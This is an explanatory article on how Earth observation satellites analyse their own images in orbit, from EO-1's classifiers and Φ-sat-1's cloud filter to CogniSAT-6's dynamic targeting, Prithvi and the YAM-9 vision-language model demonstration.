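# YAM-9: the satellite that described its own images in orbit

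## How satellite pictures normally reach the people who use them

On 16 April 2026 YAM-9, a satellite from the space infrastructure company Loft Orbital, used a general-purpose AI model to describe in English the contents of images it had just taken. *A satellite just learned to find things on its own* (Fernholz, 2026), published by the technology site TechCrunch on 15 June, was the first press report. The popular science site ScienceAlert later covered the story and stressed that the satellite had identified the features in its images without checking back with ground control.

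The software, NAVI-Orbital, came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), and the model, Gemma 3, came from Google DeepMind. On the ground, such models routinely describe photographs. Doing this on the satellite reverses the usual order for Earth observation satellites, which take images or other measurements of the Earth's surface or atmosphere. Normally the satellite sends its pictures down first, and people then find out what is in them.

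### From request to answer

Suppose an emergency office wants to know whether a river port has flooded. It sends the port's coordinates to a satellite operator, usually through an API, which lets one computer place orders with another. The operator fits the request into the satellite's schedule and radios the commands up when the satellite next comes within range of an antenna. If the satellite has just gone out of range, the order can wait for an orbit or longer.

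The satellite then has to pass over or near the port. Most Earth observation satellites fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the surface. At 500 km, one orbit takes about 95 minutes. The Earth turns roughly 24 degrees in that time, so each orbit crosses the equator some 2,600 km west of the one before. A single satellite with a narrow field of view may therefore need days to photograph a particular port, even if it can tilt its camera to the side. Operators shorten this wait by flying more satellites. The company Planet has launched 452 for its Dove constellation, which images more than 350 million square kilometres a day, according to *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *Resource-efficient In-orbit Detection of Earth Objects* (2024) reports that cloud obscures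 67% of observations. If cloud covers the port, a satellite with an ordinary camera has to photograph it again on a later orbit.

After taking an image, the satellite stores it on board until it comes into view of a ground station, a site with an antenna that can receive its signal. Each period of visibility is called a pass. Li and colleagues calculated, using the orbits of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, that a satellite on a 95-minute orbit has about five minutes of usable contact per pass. In that time, it transmits the stored data by radio or laser, a step known as the downlink. It sends any remaining data on a later pass.

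On the ground, computers correct the raw data and match the pixels to a map. Algorithms and human analysts then search the result for whatever the customer asked about. Sarah Preston of Loft Orbital told ScienceAlert that customers place an order, wait for collection and downlink, then run a ready-made algorithm on the image. *AI-Enabled Onboard Edge Computing for Satellite Intelligence in Disaster Management*, from UN-SPIDER, the United Nations programme that promotes the use of space data in disasters, says the conventional route takes hours or even days. That estimate starts when the satellite takes the image, so it excludes the wait for the satellite to arrive.

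### More data than the link can carry

The gaps between passes matter more because a satellite with a high-resolution camera often cannot send down all its stored data in one pass. A hypothetical satellite, for example, flies at 500 km, and the point directly beneath it moves over the ground at about 7.06 km a second. Its camera covers a strip, or swath, 20 km wide. Each pixel represents a square metre of ground, and the camera records four colour bands at 12 bits each.

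- Ground imaged each second: 7.06 km × 20 km, or about 141 square kilometres, which makes 141 million pixels.
- Data produced each second: 141 million pixels × 4 bands × 12 bits, or about 6.8 gigabits before compression.
- Data returned in a ten-minute pass at 500 megabits a second: 600 × 0.5, or 300 gigabits.
- Imaging time that this represents: 300 ÷ 6.8, or about 44 seconds.

Ten minutes of transmission therefore returns images of a strip about 310 km long, a small part of one orbit around the planet. At this altitude, a pass lasts ten minutes only when the satellite crosses nearly overhead. In a five-minute pass, the average from Li and colleagues, the strip would be half as long. Compressing the images at a ratio of four to one would let a ten-minute pass carry about three minutes of imaging. Operators also switch their cameras off over places nobody has asked about, and they can rent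 time on more ground stations.

WorldView-3, a large commercial imaging satellite, has a faster link but a similar problem. Li and colleagues report that it can photograph up to 680,000 square kilometres a day, that a scene of 13 by 112 km takes up roughly 40 gigabits after compression, and that its fastest radio channel carries 1,200 megabits a second. At that rate one scene takes 33 seconds to send, and a five-minute contact is long enough to send nine. A full day's imaging is about 467 scenes, which would take more than four hours of continuous transmission, or some 52 five-minute contacts. The satellite circles the Earth only about 15 times a day. However, 680,000 square kilometres is a maximum, and customers may order much less on an ordinary day.

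Smaller satellites can send down far less data. *Resource-efficient In-orbit Detection of Earth Objects* gives the example of a six-minute contact at 100 megabits a second, which returns at most 4.39 gigabytes, a little less than one WorldView-3 scene.

When a satellite takes images faster than it can transmit them, the delay keeps growing. Li and colleagues simulated a satellite that took a picture every two seconds and could transmit at 30 megabits a second for only three seconds in each minute. Both the average and the longest delay kept climbing, because every new image joined a longer queue. They chose those settings, and a faster link would have slowed the growth, but the queue shrinks only if the camera stops or the satellite transmits images faster than it takes them. *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* (2026), a study for Italy's IRIDE satellite programme,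 identifies crises as the times when conventional systems run into delays and saturated links. If a satellite gives every image equal priority, it uses much of its limited transmission time to send pictures of cloud.

### Analysing the image before sending it

One remedy is onboard processing, in which the satellite's computer analyses the data before sending anything to the ground. For the flooded port, the computer might correct the image, mask out the clouds, trace the edge of the water and transmit only the outline. *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation* (2026) describes a satellite that works this way as a data-reduction stage, and treats the method as a complement to ordinary compression. Compression reduces the data for every part of an image, while onboard processing discards the parts that nobody needs. This works only if the computer identifies those parts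 correctly.

Processing images on board can save a lot of data and time. UN-SPIDER cites delivery within minutes instead of hours or days, and up to 80% less transmitted data, though the 80% figure is for one manufacturer's platform, STAR.VISION's. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) gives larger savings, with kilobytes of alerts instead of gigabytes of raw images, and fractions of a second instead of hours or days. The last comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because a fraction of a second is the time the onboard computer needs to reach a result. The alert still has to travel to the ground, through a station in view or another satellite. Onboard processing also doesn't shorten the wait for the satellite to reach the port, and clouds can still block its view.

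The analysis is usually done by a trained model, a neural network whose internal numbers, called parameters or weights, engineers have adjusted using example data. Running the trained model on new data is called inference. For example, a network trained on thousands of labelled harbour photographs performs inference when it marks the ships in a new picture of the port. Training normally happens on the ground beforehand, so the satellite needs only enough computing power for inference.

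The simplest kind of model for this work is a fixed-category classifier, which can assign only the labels it was built or trained for. A cloud detector sorts each part of an image into "cloud" or "clear", so if wildfire smoke drifts into the picture, the detector has to label it as one or the other. Adding a label for smoke means retraining the network. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, which is to download new images, label them, retrain the model on the ground and upload the new weights. Every step is limited by bandwidth, power or heat, so models in space often stay as they were at launch. However, UN-SPIDER notes that the satellite company Open Cosmos lets operators install or update models after launch.

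Developers train a foundation model on a broad body of data, and users can then apply it to many tasks. NASA gives the example of Prithvi, which was trained partly on images from the Landsat 8 satellite and can help detect the scars that fires leave on the land. The large language models behind chatbots are also foundation models, trained on text.

Gemma 3 is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and answers in text. Given the picture of the port and asked whether water covers the quay, it can reply in a sentence. According to Li and colleagues, VLMs typically have more than a billion parameters, compared with tens of millions for the networks that satellites have traditionally used.

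A prompt is the instruction that a user types. ScienceAlert gives the example "find me all the railway hubs in this country", though a satellite could answer that only for the ground in its own images. A prompt takes up a few hundred bytes, so an operator can send a new one up on any pass. *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines a model that has to recognise the parts of other spacecraft. It treats retraining and multi-gigabyte updates after launch as impractical, which leaves the wording of the prompt as the main thing an operator can change. The wording materially affected performance, so although a prompt is convenient to change, the effect of changing it is somewhat unpredictable.

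A model works zero-shot when it has had no training examples from the task or instrument in question. For example, a VLM works zero-shot when it judges whether a picture shows a flooded port without having trained on pictures labeled "flooded port", or when it interprets images from an unfamiliar camera. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), the JPL team's preprint on the April demonstration, uses the term for a model that the team had not adjusted to YAM-9's camera. A large model can be zero-shot in this sense even though its general training data may well include aerial photographs.

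### What limits a computer in orbit

A VLM demands more of the satellite's computer than a cloud detector does because of how it produces an answer. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three phases. First, the model cuts the image into patches and converts them into visual tokens, numerical units it can process alongside text. Next, it processes these tokens together with the prompt and keeps the intermediate results in a working store called the key-value cache. Finally, it writes the answer one token at a time, reading from the cache and adding to it at each step. The computer has to stay on throughout and hold everything in memory.

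Power is the first constraint. A satellite in low Earth orbit runs on its solar panels and, in the Earth's shadow, on its batteries. Steering, communications and the camera take priority for that power. Even a satellite built to run AI chips has little to spare. Google launched one, a prototype called Suncatcher, on 1 October 2026. According to 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026), a Chinese news report, it generates at most about a kilowatt, roughly what an electric room heater draws, and can switch on only one of its four AI chips at a time.

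Heat is harder to get rid of in space than on Earth, because there is no air to carry it away and the satellite can only radiate it. Suncatcher's chip can run for about 20 minutes before it has to cool. Huang and colleagues measured a much tighter limit on a satellite of their own, where the computer's enclosure warmed from 45 to 55°C in 48 seconds while a VLM was running, and the satellite then cut the power. In a typical three-minute session on the two satellites they used, a fairly small model with two billion parameters processed only eight frames, or one about every 22 seconds. The satellite in the worked example would pass over about 155 km of ground in that time.

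Radiation also causes interruptions. A charged particle that strikes a chip can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back, which engineers call a single-event upset. The satellite's fault protection responds to such errors by restarting the computer, even in the middle of a task. In Huang and colleagues' satellite records, restarts came as often as once a minute in the worst cases.

Finally, memory limits the size of the model. Li and colleagues tested two versions of the VLM Qwen2-VL on the ground, using a Jetson Orin NX, a compact Nvidia computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, to stand in for a satellite. Only the version with two billion parameters fitted in memory. It answered 55.9% of the questions in a benchmark on satellite images correctly, compared with 68.0% for the version with seven billion. A model that fits on board may therefore be noticeably worse than one run on the ground, at least within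 that family and on that hardware. YAM-9 carries a more capable computer from the same Nvidia range, the Jetson AGX Orin.

A shutdown also wipes the working memory, so the model has to restart even a nearly complete answer from the beginning. Huang and colleagues wrote software, OrbitWeaver, that periodically copies the model's intermediate results to permanent storage and resumes from the last copy after a restart. It has to copy often enough to avoid repeating much work, but not so often that it slows the model and wears out the storage. The team tested it on ground copies of the satellites' computers, using records of real interruptions, and it finished requests up to 4.07 times as fast as the alternatives they tried. They then ran it for 72 hours on the two satellites, where it resumed work after repeated shutdowns.

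## 2003 to 2025: satellites that sorted their images into fixed categories

Satellites were finding things in their own images more than twenty years before YAM-9, on computers far too weak to run a VLM. Engineers chose the categories in advance, and each satellite could search only for those. NASA's Earth Observing-1 looked for heat, floodwater, snow and ice, the European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1 looked for cloud, and the commercial satellite CogniSAT-6 looked for ships and later for gaps in the cloud. Earth Observing-1 and CogniSAT-6 could also use the results to change what they photographed next.

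### Earth Observing-1 schedules its own follow-up images

NASA launched Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) in November 2000 to test new land-imaging instruments. After the one-year main mission, JPL gave it the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software that analysed images on board and rearranged the satellite's schedule in response. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes the system. The software analysed images from Hyperion, an instrument that recorded a strip of ground 7.5 km wide in 220 narrow bands of visible and infrared light, with pixels 30 m across. Each observation by the satellite's three instruments filled more than 20 gigabits of storage, and the satellite had about eight ten-minute contacts with the ground per day.

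The software had 128 megabytes of memory and could run about four million instructions a second, when a desktop computer could run two or three billion. Because of these limits, it used only 12 of Hyperion's 220 bands and only partly corrected the data. The team ran it on the data recorder's processor rather than the one that controlled the satellite, which gave the mission some protection if the experiment went wrong.

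The classifiers told materials apart by how much light they reflect or emit in each band. Fresh lava glows in the infrared, so the heat detector looked for peaks there. The cloud detector compared the brightness in six bands with fixed thresholds. To find a flood, the software used ratios between bands to separate water from land, then compared the number of water pixels with the number in an earlier image of the same place. In *ASE Floodwater Classifier Development for EO-1 Hyperion Imagery*, Ip, Dohm and Baker report that two floodwater classifiers were ready for upload in early 2004. The mission used onboard flood detection to follow a rare monsoon flood in Australia's Diamantina basin.

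Snow and ice were harder, because they look much like each other and like cloud. *Onboard Classifiers for Science Event Detection on a Remote Sensing Spacecraft* (Castano, Mazzoni and colleagues, 2006) compared several ways to tell them apart. In one, an expert plotted the spectra of 175 sample pixels, wrote rules to separate them, and added more rules to fix mistakes in the resulting maps, ending with a chain of twenty steps. In another, the team trained a support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method. It calculated a score for each class by multiplying a pixel's brightness in each of 11 bands by a learned weight and adding up the results, then assigned the pixel to the class with the best score.

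An expert labelled 100 images by hand, half for training and half for testing. Precision is the share of the pixels assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of the pixels in a class that the classifier found. All figures are percentages.

| Class | Share of test pixels | Expert's rules: precision | Expert's rules: recall | Trained model: precision | Trained model: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
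| Cloud | 17 | 77.2 | 55.1 | 83.3 | 65.7 |
| Ice | 2 | 53.3 | 49.7 | 39.9 | 47.8 |
| Land | 59 | 93.7 | 95.7 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| Snow | 14 | 71.4 | 84.3 | 78.5 | 77.4 |
| Water | 8 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 63.6 | 66.1 |

The expert's rules labelled 82.9% of all pixels correctly and the trained model 81.3%. Land raised both figures considerably, because it was easy to recognise and made up more than half the pixels. Both methods missed about half the ice. Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the expert's hand-made labels, which left out small lakes that both methods found.

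A map this rough could still show that sea ice was breaking up, because the satellite didn't need to get each pixel right. Nor could it compare two images pixel by pixel, since a timing uncertainty of one second shifted the picture by about 7 km. Castano and colleagues used proportions instead. The software declared a break-up if both of these conditions held:

- (cloud + unclassified) ÷ all pixels < 60%
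- (snow + ice) ÷ (snow + ice + water) < 86%

The first condition rejected scenes with too little visible surface. The second required open water to make up more than 14% of the snow, ice and water in view. The test counted snow and ice together, so confusing one with the other did not change the result.

When a classifier found an event, the software passed a goal, like another image of the same place, to an onboard planner called CASPER. The planner added the new observation to the schedule and looked for conflicts, such as two observations that together needed more power than the satellite had. It repaired conflicts one at a time until none remained, by moving, adding or deleting an activity or by changing the level of detail. This took tens of minutes. A fully detailed plan for a week of about 100 observations would have filled 224 megabytes of memory. CASPER had 32 megabytes, so it planned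 roughly the next six hours in detail and kept the rest as an outline.

A separate program turned the plan into commands and checked each one again before sending it, for instance to confirm that the battery would keep a safe reserve. The satellite's original fault protection remained as a last defence. If the planner left an instrument on too long, either the command program or the fault protection could switch it off.

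EO-1 first detected clouds on board in March 2003. From April 2004 it analysed images on board and took new ones based on the results, and the experiment met its full success criteria on 14 May. On 1 December 2004 the trained model found open water in an image of South Georgia, near Antarctica, and the satellite photographed the scene again on 3 December. Castano and colleagues put typical response times at hours, but EO-1 could photograph a given place in daylight at most about five times in 16 days. However quickly the software analysed the first image, a follow-up might have to wait until the satellite next passed over.

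JPL planned the experiment as a demonstration, but its software operated the satellite until the mission ended in 2017. NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* reports a total of more than 67,000 images and about three million commands. The software also became part of a network that let other satellites and ground instruments request images from EO-1 automatically. More than 35% of the images triggered by volcano alerts showed active heat, over 100 times the rate for a sensor that monitored continuously. Many of those alerts came from outside the satellite, so the figure measures the whole network's performance, not just that of EO-1's classifiers.

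EO-1's processor remained slow to the end of its mission. Wagstaff, Altinok and colleagues (2017), in *Cloud Filtering and Novelty Detection using Onboard Machine Learning*, tested two new cloud detectors on the satellite between November 2016 and March 2017. One used decision trees, which sort each pixel through a series of yes-or-no tests. It detected cloud in six of eight cloudy scenes, but mistook snow or bright ground for cloud in two clear ones. It took an average of 52 minutes to process a three-band image of 256 by 1,024 pixels. The other detector, which only compared each pixel with learned thresholds, took 18 minutes.

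### Φ-sat-1 discards cloudy images

Φ-sat-1, which the European Space Agency (ESA) launched in September 2020, analysed the same number of pixels, also in three bands, in about a third of a second. It was the size of a cereal box and carried a Myriad 2, a low-power Intel chip for running neural networks. Intel says the same chip is in many smart cameras and a $99 drone. Spacecraft normally use chips hardened against radiation, which can be two decades behind commercial ones. The Myriad 2 was a commercial chip, so engineers first tested it in a radiation beam at the physics laboratory CERN for 36 hours, and it passed without modification.

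The chip ran a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters across an image to pick out edges, textures and larger shapes. *CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020) describes the network's design and pre-launch tests. The network took a tile of 512 by 512 pixels, covering 30 by 30 km, and gave the probability that it was cloudy, meaning that cloud covered at least 70% of it. The satellite was to discard the cloudy tiles and send down the rest.

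The team had no pictures from the new camera to train on, so it took 21,546 images from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites, converted them to resemble the new camera's output, and added a noisy copy of each. Because most showed either complete cloud cover or none, the team trained the network in two stages. It first counted a tile as cloudy at 30% cover, which taught the network what clouds look like. Then it froze the layers that had learned this and retrained only the final layers with the 70% rule.

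Losing a good picture is worse than sending down a useless one, so the team trained the network to treat the first mistake as more serious. Training reduces a penalty that grows as the network's answer departs from the correct label. For a cloudy tile to which the network gives a cloud probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*. For a clear tile, the usual penalty is −log(1 − *p*), which the team doubled. Rating a clear tile 90% likely to be cloudy therefore carried twice the penalty of rating a cloudy tile 90% likely to be clear.

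The network gave the right answer for 92% of tiles. About 1% were clear tiles that it called cloudy, and 6.8% were cloudy tiles that it called clear. These are shares of all tiles. Expressed another way:

- Cloudy tiles it caught: 32.5 ÷ (32.5 + 6.8), or 83%.
- Clear tiles it would have thrown away: 1 ÷ (1 + 59.7), or just under 2%.
- Cloudy tiles among those it would have sent down: 6.8 ÷ (6.8 + 59.7), or about 10%.

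The team calculated these results over all 43,092 tiles in its collection, including those used for training, so the network might do somewhat worse on new images. It did much worse on 24 difficult scenes with salt lakes, snow or ice, getting 16 right and identifying only two of the eight cloudy ones. It also assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. It gave a 1% chance of cloud to a picture of the Bonneville salt flats under thick fog, which it had never learned to recognise, and 99% to a view of the Aral Sea in which cloud covered 35% and much of the rest was ice.

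Even when the satellite classified a tile correctly, it could discard clear parts of the image. A tile with exactly 70% cloud still shows 270 square kilometres of clear ground, and the satellite would discard all of it. The *CloudScout* team suggested marking clouds pixel by pixel instead, so that the satellite could blank out only the cloudy parts. *The Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni, 2021) describes the mission's network as working pixel by pixel, and ESA's *Cloud mask from ɸ-sat-1* (2020) shows a map of cloud probabilities that the satellite produced.

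At first the satellite kept every image and the network's decision about it, so the team could check the decisions on the ground. ESA (2020) reported that the network had correctly sorted the first data into cloudy and non-cloudy. Intel estimated that discarding cloudy images reduced bandwidth use by about 30%. Giuffrida and colleagues call the mission the first official attempt to run such a network on a dedicated AI chip aboard a satellite, which is a narrower claim than calling it the first satellite to analyse its own images.

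ESA followed it with Φsat-2, launched on 16 August 2024. Its cloud detector distinguishes several classes of cloud, and, according to ESA's *AI for cloud detection*, operators can easily change the threshold for a usable image. The entry *Φsat-2* in the World Meteorological Organization's satellite database lists other tasks, such as monitoring ships, fires and marine pollution and mapping streets. Φsat-2 could therefore look for many more things than its predecessor, but it used separate AI applications to do so.

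### CogniSAT-6 counts ships

Ubotica, the Irish company that built and tested Φ-sat-1's AI technology, later supplied the camera-and-computer payload for CogniSAT-6. The British company Open Cosmos built the satellite, which launched in March 2024. It is about the size of a briefcase, orbits at 500 km and carries the Myriad X, the successor to Φ-sat-1's chip. Its camera resolves about 5 m per pixel.

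Ubotica's announcement in SatNews, a satellite industry publication, said the satellite detected every vessel in a 20 by 40 km area within 90 seconds in its first raw image, of the port of Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. At 5 m per pixel, the area is 32 million pixels and a 50 m ship is ten pixels long. A small fishing boat would cover only one or two, so "every vessel" can hardly include the smallest boats. The announcement included no vessel count from another source and no rate of missed ships or false alarms.

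Ubotica also stressed that the model, though trained to find ships, had no prior training on the satellite's own images. The company said in a second announcement, which SatNews carried in August 2024, that it had made simulated images to match the new camera's output. The Φ-sat-1 team had used the same remedy four years earlier.

The August announcement also reported 142 ships off Khor Fakkan in the United Arab Emirates and 37 at Galveston in Texas. The software processed 21.3 square kilometres a second at Khor Fakkan. At that speed the Jeddah scene would take about 38 seconds, leaving more than half of the 90 seconds for other steps such as reading out the camera. The satellite could report each ship's position, size and direction, and it sent the results through a network of other satellites without waiting for a ground station. Users could then compare the list with ships' identification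 signals to find any ships that had switched theirs off.

### Ninety seconds to choose where to point

Φ-sat-1 rejected cloudy pictures after taking them. JPL wanted to avoid taking them at all, and used CogniSAT-6 to test a method called dynamic targeting. The satellite photographs the ground ahead, analyses the picture, and chooses where to point its camera before it passes overhead. This all happens in a single pass, whereas EO-1 had needed a later orbit to act on what it found.

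This is simplest with two cameras. CogniSAT-6 has one, so it must tilt forward, take a picture and swing back in time to take another. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, and Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, set out the sequence:

1. Before the pass, engineers on the ground calculate a table of roll angles, which are sideways tilts of the satellite. Each angle points the camera at a different part of the strip ahead.
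2. The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground about 500 km ahead. It will be over that ground in 60 seconds if it tilted by 40 degrees, 74 seconds at 45 and 90 seconds at 50.
3. The camera passes a reduced picture to the AI chip, with only a sample of the pixels from a single greyscale band. Meanwhile the satellite starts to swing back.
4. A convolutional neural network marks the cloudy pixels. The software averages them along the direction of flight, which leaves one row of numbers showing how cloudy each position is from left to right.
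5. The software slides a window of fixed width along the row, picks the position with the least cloud and looks up its roll angle in the table. It has six seconds for the whole analysis, from the picture to the angle.
6. The satellite rolls to that angle and photographs the ground almost directly below.

Suppose the row has six positions, with 90, 80, 20, 10, 30 and 70% cloud, and the window is three positions wide. The four possible windows average 63, 37, 20 and 37% cloud. The software chooses the third, so the satellite points slightly to one side of its track.

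The ground also moves while the satellite selects a clear patch to photograph. At the equator, the Earth's surface turns at about 465 m a second, so it moves nearly 42 km in 90 seconds. The table of roll angles has to allow for this, or the satellite would photograph the wrong place.

The camera's slow readout was another obstacle. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* that a readout of several minutes is harmless in normal operations, where nobody needs the picture immediately. Dynamic targeting needs it within seconds, which is why the picture was reduced.

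According to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), the first flight test took place in mid-July 2025, and the satellite completed the process in less than 90 seconds without human involvement. The article also describes the satellite cancelling a picture when the scene ahead is cloudy, whereas the algorithm in the sequence above always picks the clearest window, even under full cloud cover. The tests continued until September and showed that the loop can run fast enough, but neither the article nor the team's presentation gives a figure for how much more clear ground the satellite photographed.

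Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite already looked ahead to avoid cloud, using a camera in routine operations to steer its greenhouse gas instrument towards clear sky. CogniSAT-6's approach is appealing because the same loop could target other things with a different classifier. JPL planned to look for storms next, and then for wildfires and volcanic eruptions. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) reports large gains from using the method on volcanic plumes, given a good classifier, but notes that cloud avoidance was the only use to have flown by July 2025. Few satellites can turn quickly enough to use the method.

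Researchers have since tried to give the satellite more warning and a wider choice of targets. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026), by JPL researchers, adds data from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and can see far beyond the next 500 km. *Multi-Asset New Observing Systems Flight Demonstration* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned test in which several satellites cooperate, so that one can find a target and another can photograph it. Loft Orbital, the company behind YAM-9, is one of the partners.

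Another team has used onboard image analysis to steer a spacecraft continuously. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a model, trained aboard the spacecraft, that located the Moon in a stream of images. The software smoothed the measured positions and turned them into pointing commands. In early tests the spacecraft kept swinging past the Moon, but on 26 and 30 January 2026 it followed the Moon much better.

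### What a new category cost

Ubotica promotes its system as an easy way to train, test and install models for hundreds of uses, but each new use still needs a model. To make CogniSAT-6 find oil slicks instead of ships, developers would have to train a model on the ground with labelled pictures of slicks, real or simulated. They would then have to convert the model to run on the satellite's chip and test it again, because the conversion can change its answers. The *CloudScout* team had to store each of its network's weights in 16 bits instead of 32, and warned that the effect was unpredictable. After these tests, the developers would upload the model and check its first results, as the Φ-sat-1 team did by keeping every image. With a VLM, an operator can at least try a new target by changing the prompt.

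Labelling took much of the effort. Castano and colleagues found that machine learning cut the expert's time on EO-1's snow and ice classifiers to about a tenth of what the hand-written rules had needed, but an expert still had to label the 100 images. They called the labelling very tedious and built a tool to speed it up. The tool trained a rough classifier on a few labels, showed the user the result, and let the user correct mistakes and retrain the classifier.

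Testing could take longer still when new software had control of the satellite. Each version of EO-1's autonomy software typically went through about 100 system tests on workstations, and tracking down every anomaly could take several hundred runs. Chien and colleagues reported that testing a single version took weeks or months. Much of this testing was needed because the software commanded a mission that had cost over $100 million, and a classifier that only labelled pictures would need less. By 2016 Wagstaff and colleagues could also add new classifiers without changing the program each time. They uploaded the general code for running decision trees once and could then send up new trees as data. They trained their cloud detector on only four hand-labelled images, so adding a simple category could take fairly little work.

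Satellites could also need a new model to detect a familiar category. *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (2023) uses Φ-sat-1's detector as its example of a network that engineers must adapt to a new camera. CogniSAT-6 needed a new model even though its camera stayed the same. The camera reads its colour bands one after another, so the bands no longer lined up when the satellite tilted forward by 50 degrees. JPL's first cloud classifiers for the test relied on several bands, and the team had to replace them with one that used only the greyscale band.

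Training in orbit removes some of these steps. ESA Φ-lab's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS* describes how Oxford University and Trillium Technologies trained a cloud detector aboard a satellite from the Italian company D-Orbit. Joukhadar and colleagues still describe such updating in orbit as rare in 2026.

EO-1 also tried a way to search without any categories. In its last months it ran an algorithm that scored each pixel by how much it stood out from its surroundings:

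S = (1/M) × Σ |p − i| × P(i)

Here *p* is the pixel's brightness, P(i) is the number of nearby pixels with brightness *i*, and M scales the score so that its highest possible value is 1. A bright roof among dark fields scores high because it differs from nearly everything around it. An earlier version on the small satellite IPEX had picked out small lakes in Tibet with no training on lakes. On EO-1, mountains, streambeds, buildings and the edges of clouds scored high. The algorithm produced only a score, so someone on the ground still had to look at the image to tell whether it showed a village or a cloud.

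## 2025 and early 2026: general-purpose AI models reach orbit

A model that can describe any scene has to recognise far more than the clouds and ships that earlier satellites were used to detect, and it has to produce text. Between 2024 and early 2026, several teams ran foundation models in orbit that could do part of this. NASA's Prithvi performed several kinds of image analysis but produced only labels and maps. Language models on satellites and the International Space Station (ISS) generated text, but mostly about other text or temperature readings rather than images.

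### Prithvi runs several tasks from one encoder

NASA and IBM trained Prithvi, a foundation model for data about the Earth's surface, on 13 years of images from the Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellites. NASA calls it the first geospatial foundation model in orbit. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025) describe reducing the model to a sixteenth of its size, adapting it to a new satellite camera and running it on a computer mounted outside the ISS.

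Φsat-2 carried a separate AI application for each task. Du's team instead divided the work between an encoder, which turns an image into numbers that are useful for many tasks, and small networks called heads, each of which turns those numbers into one kind of answer. The encoder works in four steps:

1. It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels across.
2. It converts each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers and adds information about the patch's position. It also creates one extra list to represent the whole image.
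3. A series of layers compares the lists with each other and updates them, so that each patch's numbers come to reflect its surroundings. A dark patch among fields may end up with different numbers from an equally dark patch beside a mountain ridge.
4. It passes the 197 finished lists to a head.

One head, a two-layer network, classifies an image as cloudy or not using only the list for the whole image. Another head maps the clouds by arranging the other 196 lists in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarging the grid in stages until every pixel has a label. The team trained each head on labelled examples and left the encoder unchanged, so all the heads could share it.

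The five heads that the team built for the compact encoder all share it, so the encoder and heads together need about 101 megabytes, while five complete models would need about 394. The encoder takes up 73 megabytes, and each head takes up between about 0.5 and 11. To add a task after launch, operators still have to train a head on labelled examples, but they can send just the head to the satellite.

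The original encoder has 303 million weights and takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, too much for many satellite computers. Du and colleagues shortened each patch's list from 1,024 numbers to 256. Most of the weights are in tables that convert one list into another, and a table's size grows roughly with the square of the list's length. The encoder with lists a quarter as long therefore has about one sixteenth as many weights, or 19 million.

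The team then trained the small model to imitate the large one, a technique that engineers call distillation. The large model received a whole image and reconstructed it. The small model received only 49 of the 196 patches and had to fill in the other 147. Training adjusted the small model to reduce the average squared difference between the two reconstructions:

L = (1/n) × Σ (s − t)²

Here *s* and *t* are the small and large models' values at the same point in a hidden patch, and *n* is the number of values compared. To fill the gaps well, the small model has to learn patterns such as how a river or a field boundary usually continues. After training, the team kept the small model's encoder and discarded the part that reconstructs images.

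Du and colleagues compared the compact model with the original on five tasks, using public collections of labelled satellite images.

| Task | What the head produces | Labelled data | Compact model compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud detection by tile | Cloudy (over 70% cloud) or not | 2,052 Sentinel-2 tiles | Within one percentage point |
| Cloud mapping | Cloud or clear for each pixel | The same tiles | Within one percentage point |
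| Flood mapping | Water or not for each pixel | 446 scenes from 11 floods | Similar |
| Landslide mapping | Landslide or not for each pixel | 4,884 images of mountain regions | Similar |
| Biomass estimation | Tonnes of vegetation above ground per hectare | 11,463 scenes with Finnish forest surveys | Typical error within 3% |

Most of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs, so the compression seems to have cost little on these tasks.

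### An unfamiliar camera causes errors

Prithvi was much worse at detecting cloud in images from a camera unlike those that produced its training data. The team wanted to use it on Kanyini, a small South Australian satellite that launched in August 2024. Each pixel from Kanyini's camera covers 75 m, compared with 10 to 20 m for Sentinel-2, so one pixel often mixes several kinds of ground. The two cameras also record different brightness values for the same surface.

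With heads trained on Sentinel-2 images, the compact model correctly sorted only 39.8% of Kanyini's tiles into cloudy and clear, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. The team scored the maps by intersection over union, which divides the area that both the model's map and the reference map assign to a class by the area that either assigns to it. Averaged over the classes, the cloud maps scored 37.2%. The flood maps scored 82.4%, slightly higher than on Sentinel-2 images that the team had held back for testing.

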